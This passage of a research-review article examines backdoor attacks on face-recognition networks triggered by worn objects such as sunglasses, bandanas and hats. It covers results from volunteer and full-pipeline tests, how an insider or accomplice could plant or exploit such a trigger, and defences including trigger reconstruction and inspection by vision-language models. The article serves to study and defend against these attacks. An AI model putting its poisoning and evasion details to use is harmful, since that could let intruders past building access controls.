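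For the test with real objects, the researchers photographed participants from various angles, 50 times with a trigger and 50 times without. They also tested edited pictures, some of them printed out and photographed again. MTCNN aligned the faces, and the network classified each pair of pictures as showing the same person or different people. For comparison, they trained other networks using a pasted-on picture of the same green glasses or a chessboard pattern on the cheek as the trigger.

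| Trigger in the training photographs | Edited pictures | Printed and photographed again | Real object |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bandana, drawn by the program | 99.0% | 94.5% | 91.6% |
| Green glasses, drawn by the program | 91.1% | 84.0% | 80.5% |
| Green glasses, pasted | 91.3% | 59.2% | 63.3% |
| Chessboard pattern, pasted | 84.8% | 58.1% | 68.8% |

The pasted glasses worked as well as the generated ones in digital tests, but did 17 points worse when people wore the real pair. In the Hanoi results, pasted sunglasses also poorly predicted how real ones would perform. Clean accuracy on the participants' photographs was 95.6% for the network with the glasses backdoor and 93.6% for the one with the bandana backdoor.

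These percentages make the attacks look more effective than they were, because a failed attack can still score close to 50%. Wang and colleagues count a success whenever the network misjudges a pair that contains the trigger. Half of the pairs in their main test collection show one person and half show two, so a network that gave the same answer to every pair would be wrong about half the time. Two other attacks in their comparison, one that overlays a faint wave pattern and one that slightly warps the picture, evidently failed but still scored between 47% and 50%. With 48% as the floor, the real green glasses achieved about 63% of the possible gain, the bandana about 84%, and the pasted glasses about 29%.

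The results are still useful evidence because the participants' faces were presumably not in a collection of pictures from the web. The network therefore had to respond to the object on people it had not been trained on, as it would with an outsider. The only earlier test of this kind with a known number of wearers used the five friends in Berkeley. Wang and colleagues do not say how many people took part, and the 50 trigger photographs could come from a handful of them. The target also came from the public collection, so an attacker at a real door would probably still need an accomplice who had registered while wearing the same object.

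### Complete systems

Le Roux and colleagues made the most thorough test of complete systems. They combined two detectors, two antispoofing networks and five networks that produce embeddings into 20 different pipelines, and planted a backdoor in one network at a time. Software added the triggers to the original pictures, before the detector had processed them. The researchers then multiplied three rates to find out how often an attack got through:

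$$\text{survival rate}=\text{AP}_{\text{detector}}\times\text{FAR}_{\text{antispoofer}}\times\text{FAR}_{\text{embedding}}$$

AP is average precision, a measure of how reliably the detector finds the faces. FAR is the false acceptance rate. The antispoofer's FAR is the share of trigger faces it lets through, and the embedding network's FAR is the share of pairs of different people that the system wrongly matches.

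When the backdoor was in the embedding network, the antispoofer stopped most of the attacks. When tested alone, these backdoors matched different people who carried the same trigger up to 100% of the time. In the pipeline that the researchers describe in most detail, only about 20% of the faces with a pasted patch got past the antispoofer, so the survival rate could not exceed about 20%. A wave pattern spread over the whole face had a survival rate of up to 71%.

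It would be wrong to apply the 20% figure to real sunglasses. An antispoofer checks for signs that a face is artificial, and a square of random colours pasted onto a photograph may well look artificial, while a live person in ordinary sunglasses may not. But sunglasses also cover the eyes, which could lower the network's confidence that the person is alive. Only a test with real wearers can show which effect is larger.

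The formula also includes the antispoofer only once, although the accomplice who registers while wearing the trigger may have to get past it too. If the attacker and the accomplice each had a 20% chance, both would succeed on their first try in only 4% of cases. Both could try again, however, and the accomplice needs to succeed only once.

Le Roux and colleagues also used the solid glasses from the Berkeley study as a trigger, but against the antispoofer instead of the embedding network. They drew the glasses on pictures of fake faces, such as printed photographs, and labelled the pictures "live". Both antispoofing networks accepted 100% of the fakes with glasses. The attack survived the pipeline mentioned above 52.5% of the time.

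This last figure comes from a test in which the embedding network had no backdoor. Since none of the three rates can exceed 100%, the network must still have matched at least 52.5% of the pairs of different people who had the same glasses drawn on their faces. Chen, Shen and colleagues found something similar when they covered the eyes in both pictures. An accomplice who registers in large, distinctive sunglasses might therefore let other wearers in without any poisoning, at least where the system matches faces as loosely as this one did. A test of real sunglasses on an open-set system would need an untampered network for comparison, as the tests on fixed lists had, to separate the backdoor's effect from the effect of hiding everyone's eyes.

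The detector can be the weak point too. In one attack, a trigger made it misplace the eyes and mouth as if they were rotated by 30 degrees. Alignment then produced crooked faces unlike any in the later networks' training data, and the survival rate reached 93.4%. The triggers were blue squares and wave patterns, so the result is a warning about detectors but provides little evidence about accessories.

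Some systems also check the quality of the picture. Le Roux and colleagues mention such checks but leave them out because they consider them less relevant to cameras that film people in uncontrolled surroundings. A staff entrance is more controlled, and a quality check there might reject any face with covered eyes. Sunglasses, the best trigger in the volunteer studies, would then be useless.

### Whose photographs train the network?

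Chen, Shen and colleagues call poisoning the training data "far from feasible", because attackers usually know little about the system and have no access to the data used to train someone else's network. They had a reason to stress this, since they were proposing a rival attack that needs no such access, but their point holds for many products.

How far the volunteer results carry over depends on what the company does with its employees' photographs. If it uses them to retrain the last layers of a network, as in the Chicago experiments, a dishonest employee who handles the photographs has the access needed for the attack. If it buys a finished network and only stores one embedding for each employee, it has no training set to poison. The attacker would have to poison the supplier's collection, or a public one that the supplier uses.

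Public collections are large and come from the web, so a few thousand poisoned pictures might get into one. But mislabelled faces are a known problem in these collections, and CASIA-WebFace had enough of them that Wang and colleagues cleaned it before they started. A supplier who cleaned the data after the attack would be looking for pictures that don't match their names, which includes every poisoned picture in a dirty-label attack. Wang and colleagues don't report what would have happened if they had cleaned the data after poisoning it.

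The two arrangements also differ when somebody joins or leaves. With a fixed list, the company has to retrain the network to add a new name, and each retraining plants the backdoor again as long as the poisoned photographs stay in the senior employee's folder. If that employee leaves and the company deletes the folder, the next version of the network should be free of the backdoor. A bought network needs no retraining when people come and go, so a backdoor from the supplier would stay until the company replaced the network.

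## Can the trigger object be identified by inspecting the model?

A company that buys a finished network has no training photographs to search, so it can examine only the network itself. Raj and colleagues built a method for this situation, and for 37 of 50 backdoored networks, its first five guesses included an accessory of the right type and colour. But it wrongly flagged half of the clean networks, and they tested it only on accessories that software had pasted onto faces. Detectors designed for other kinds of trigger have done badly when the trigger is a real object.

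### Four standard detectors

Wenger and colleagues ran four published detectors on models with backdoors for the six effective objects, leaving out the earrings. Neural Cleanse examines the model, looking for a small change to the picture that would make the model give every face the same name. It flagged 10% of the sunglasses models and none of the bandana models. The other three examine photographs. Activation Clustering and Spectral Signatures look for training photographs that the network processes unusually, and STRIP blends each new photograph with ordinary ones to check whether the predicted name stays the same. None of the three caught more than 54% of the photographs with the trigger for any object.

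The trigger object is hard to identify mainly because a face with the object activates many of the same neurons, the network's units of calculation, as a face without it. Wenger and colleagues measured the correlation between the two sets of activations, where 1 is a perfect match and 0 is no relation, and found values from 0.33 to 0.86 across six objects and two late layers of the network. They suggest that the network can already represent objects like sunglasses, unlike a block of random pixels, because such objects resemble what appears in ordinary photographs.

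The overlap may not explain everything. Sunglasses had the lowest correlations, 0.60 and 0.33, but Spectral Signatures and Activation Clustering did barely better on them than on the other objects. Spectral Signatures looks for outliers, and in the Chicago tests about 77% of the photographs under the target's name were poisoned, so the clean ones were the minority. When the researchers deleted the photographs it flagged and retrained the network, attack success fell by less than 2%. The small drop is unsurprising, because if the detector found 41% of 143 poisoned photographs, 84 remained, and 76 had been enough at the lowest poisoning rate the researchers recommend.

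Even if these detectors correctly flagged a model as backdoored, they would not identify the trigger object. Neural Cleanse comes closest, because it produces a pixel pattern that changes the predicted name, but that pattern may not look like anything a person could wear.

### From a rough pattern to an accessory

The method that Raj and colleagues presented at the International Conference on Image Processing in 2021 requires the defender to have the network, some clean photographs of faces (they used 200) and a collection of accessory pictures. It does not require any poisoned photographs.

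The first step constructs a rough pattern that pushes faces towards one name, *t*. A program searches for the pattern *v* that solves

$$\min_{v}\;\mathbb{E}_{x}\Big[\mathcal{L}_{CE}\big(\mathbf{1}_t,f(x+v)\big)+\lambda_1\,\mathcal{L}_{TV}(v)+\lambda_2\lVert v\rVert_1\Big]$$

Here *x* is a clean photograph, *v* is a grid of colour changes of the same size, and *f*(*x* + *v*) is the list of probabilities that the network returns for the changed photograph. The symbol 𝔼ₓ means an average over the clean photographs. Each of the three terms discourages a different kind of bad pattern:

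- The first is the cross-entropy loss for the name *t*, which is high when the pattern fails to make the network name *t*.
- The second, total variation, adds up the differences between neighbouring pixels of the pattern. It is high for speckled patterns and low for smooth patches.
- The third adds up the sizes of all the changes, which discourages a pattern that spreads over the whole picture.

Suppose a pattern changes 100 pixels by 50 steps each, in one colour. The third term is 5,000 wherever those pixels are. The second term, the total variation, is 2,000 if they form a 10-by-10 block, because neighbouring pixels differ only along the block's 40 outer edges. If the pixels are scattered one by one, each has four such edges and the total variation is 20,000. The second term therefore favours the block, which looks more like an object.

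The weights λ₁ and λ₂ on the last two terms start at 0.0001 and 0.05, and the program adjusts λ₂ as it runs. Without the total variation term, this step is equivalent to the one in Neural Cleanse, according to Raj and colleagues.

In the second step, the program looks for a real object. It resizes each accessory picture to several scales and slides it across the rough pattern to find where the pixel values differ least. It then pastes the accessory onto the clean faces at that place and measures the share of faces that the network names as *t*, which Raj and colleagues call the fooling rate. The program keeps the best size for each accessory and ranks the accessories by fooling rate, using the rough pattern only to place them.

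### How often it found the right accessory

Raj and colleagues used their 50 networks with single-accessory backdoors. The defender's collection held 50 sunglasses, hats, masks, bow ties and fake moustaches, similar but not identical to the attacker's (it had a different model of red sunglasses, for example). They counted an identification as correct if an accessory of the right type and colour was among the top five. For comparison, they also tried a method they call brute force, which pastes every accessory onto the faces at multiple places and sizes without using a rough pattern.

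In the table, "working trigger" means that the accessory the method retrieved had a fooling rate above 80%.

| Test | Method | Right accessory in top five | Working trigger | Average fooling rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One accessory, 50 candidates | Full method | 74% | 92% | 94% |
| | Without total variation | 66% | 86% | 94% |
| | Brute force | 56% | 82% | 91% |
| One accessory, 151 candidates | Full method | 68% | 96% | 96% |
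| | Without total variation | 60% | 96% | 97% |
| | Brute force | 38% | 84% | 90% |
| Two accessories together | Full method | 20% | 80% | 89% |
| | Without total variation | 10% | 50% | 79% |
| | Brute force | 0% | 10% | 49% |

The full method's 74% is much better than guessing. If only one of the 50 pictures matched the trigger, five random picks would include it 10% of the time. Brute force got 56% using only the network's outputs, so much of the success comes from trying accessories. A search that tried every position and size would find fooling rates at least as high as the full method's. Brute force found lower ones, so it probably skipped the best positions, which the rough pattern helps the program find.

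The researchers expanded the candidate set to 151 by adding 101 pictures of unrelated things from a general image collection. The full method then identified 34 triggers instead of 37, and brute force identified 19 instead of 28. Apparently some of the unrelated pictures also set off the backdoors.

These figures apply only if the defender knows which name the attacker targeted. A defender who doesn't must repeat the search for every name. With 1,283 names and 50 accessories, that means 1,283 rough patterns and 64,150 combinations of name and accessory.

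A rough pattern that fools a network on nearly every face can still lead to the wrong object. In the 2021 author's copy of their paper, Raj and colleagues also tried two other ways of building the pattern, on three networks. The first method's patterns fooled the networks on 94% to 100% of faces. For one network, it retrieved sunglasses that worked on 96% of faces, but for the other two it retrieved accessories that worked on only 31% and 34%. The second method, TABOR, retrieved accessories that worked on 16% to 57% of faces.

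### Two accessories at once

A backdoor that needs both a red hat and a blue bow tie is harder to find, because testing either object alone shows almost nothing. Raj and colleagues start with the same rough pattern and divide its changed pixels into two groups by position and colour. They then search for one accessory at a time, keeping the rough pattern in the other region so that the backdoor can still respond. With 50 accessories, this takes 100 tests instead of the 1,225 needed to test every pair.

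The search found the right accessories in only two of ten networks, but it usually found ones that worked. For example, a pair slightly different in colour from the attacker's fooled the network on 99.7% of faces. The defender also has to tell the program how many objects to look for, and an attacker would not disclose that number.

### Is there a backdoor at all?

To decide whether a network has a backdoor, Raj and colleagues run the search for every name and flag the network if any accessory's fooling rate exceeds a threshold. They tested this on ten backdoored and ten clean networks and averaged the results over ten repetitions. With an 80% threshold, the method flagged 94% of the backdoored networks and 50% of the clean ones. It correctly identified the attacker's target 90% of the time.

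A false positive rate of 50% makes an alarm nearly useless when backdoors are rare. If one network in 100 had a backdoor, fewer than 2% of the alarms would be correct. Changing the threshold would help only to a limited extent. The area under the curve that plots true against false positive rates across all thresholds was 0.817, so a random backdoored network scored higher than a random clean one about 82% of the time.

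Raj and colleagues interpret the false alarms as a sign that the method finds inadvertent backdoors, although they still count them as errors. A similar explanation is convincing for the backdoored networks, because the method found a working accessory for 46 of the 50 but the right type and colour for only 37. At least nine therefore responded to an accessory other than the planted one, much as the Chicago models responded to bystanders' hats. But nobody planted a backdoor in the clean networks, so an attacker's carelessness can't explain their false alarms.

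Other researchers have found triggers in networks that nobody tampered with. *Backdoor Vulnerabilities in Normally Trained Deep Learning Models* (2022) describes a normally trained network with hidden triggers that made it classify every test picture of a cat as a bird. *Trojans in Artificial Intelligence* (Reese, Kulp-McDowall and colleagues, 2026), the final report of a research programme run by the US intelligence agency IARPA, calls such weaknesses natural trojans. It traces them to shortcuts in the training data, such as always associating cows with grass, and notes that an attacker could exploit them.

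The clean face networks may have had a simpler problem, which is that a pasted mask hides much of what distinguishes one face from another in a picture of 47 by 55 pixels. The network still has to output a name, and it may output the same one for most masked faces with low confidence. These outputs count as successes in the fooling rate, but a door with an acceptance threshold of 0.85 might stay shut.

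The Chicago results are also evidence that real accessories do not commonly act as natural triggers. The untampered models gave all ten names about equally often to volunteers wearing the objects, which would be unlikely if, say, the sunglasses made the models identify most people as the same volunteer. But with only ten names and seven objects, there were far fewer combinations in which a natural trigger could turn up. Raj and colleagues do not report photographing people in the accessories that raised the false alarms, which would show whether those accessories were usable triggers.

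Whether somebody intended the behavior matters less to the company than to the researchers, because a network that identifies four in five people in a green hat as the senior employee is unsafe at the staff entrance either way. Intent matters a great deal, however, if the company wants to accuse a supplier or an insider.

### Pasted accessories, not worn ones

The search recreated the attack almost exactly because it used software to paste accessory pictures onto aligned faces, as Raj and colleagues had done when they planted the backdoors.

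If a backdoor was planted with photographs of people wearing real sunglasses, the search can find the sunglasses only if the network also responds to a flat picture of them. The volunteer studies tested the reverse, training networks on pasted objects and then showing them real ones, and their results disagreed about how well that works. Without a test of networks trained on real objects and shown pasted ones, the 74% can't be used to estimate how often the method would find a real trigger.

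The method also needs a network that returns a probability for each name, so it does not apply to a purchased network that only produces embeddings. Its results depend on which objects the defender has collected. A fake beard or a face tattoo would be missing from the 50 accessories, although a similar object in the collection might still rank highly.

The company at the staff entrance could partly solve this problem with a simple test. After the search produced its top five accessories, a few employees could wear real ones in front of the camera. If the system identified them all as the senior employee, the company would have found a working trigger, though perhaps not the one the attacker intended.

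### Vision-language models as inspectors

Vision-language models, which answer written questions about pictures, can look for triggers in photographs. Wahida, Baruwal Chhetri and colleagues (2025), in *From Detection to Correction*, showed each photograph to five of them: Grok 3, Gemini 2.5 Pro, Claude Sonnet 4, o4-mini-high and GPT-4.1. They asked the models to report anything suspicious, such as stickers, unnatural make-up or grainy textures, and to give its type, appearance and location. A photograph counted as poisoned if at least three models flagged it.

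The test covered 100 pictures from each of three collections, two of faces and one of small pictures of animals and vehicles. The vote caught all 37 poisoned pictures, 27 of them faces. It also flagged 5 of 90 clean pictures in one face collection and 1 of 83 in the other, so the abstract's claim of 100% detection accuracy is too strong. Individual models differed widely. GPT-4.1 made no mistakes on faces, while Gemini 2.5 Pro flagged 35 of the 90 clean pictures in the first face collection. Claude Sonnet 4 missed all ten poisoned pictures in the animal and vehicle collection.

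None of these triggers was a worn object. The poisoned pictures contained digitally added patches or make-up, and the prompt covers hats and glasses only if they "appear digitally inserted or inconsistent". A photograph of somebody in real sunglasses has no such flaw, so the models would probably pass it as clean. If the prompt covered all glasses, the models would flag every employee who wears them.

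A vision-language model might do better if it listed what each person was wearing and the company then counted the objects under each name. In the Chicago training sets, about 143 of the 186 photographs under the target's name showed the same object, so the count would reveal it. Wahida and colleagues did not try this. Counting would not help a company that has no training photographs, and it would not help against the Hanoi attack, in which the training photographs never visibly show the object.

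Wahida and colleagues also propose removing the trigger from flagged pictures, and report success every time. Their program adjusts the pixels until a network trained only on clean photographs gives the correct name, so it needs both that network and the correct name, which isn't available when a camera at an entrance is used to identify someone.

### Repairing a network without finding the object

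Adithya A, Samavedam and colleagues (2025), in *Prototype Guided Backdoor Defense*, try to repair the network without identifying the trigger. They train it further with an extra penalty on internal changes that move a picture towards the trigger. They report that this works against several types of trigger, including one used in a new attack on photographs of celebrities. However, the owner does not learn which object the attacker chose.

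Raj and colleagues begin by rebuilding the trigger from the finished model. Reese and colleagues describe this as arguably the most successful detection approach in the IARPA programme's competitions, though it takes a lot of computation. Examining the parameters for statistical oddities is faster but works much less well on large networks. Reese and colleagues consider complete removal of a backdoor an unsolved problem, because weaknesses may remain after a repair. A company that repaired its network without identifying the object would not know which accessory to test at the door afterwards.
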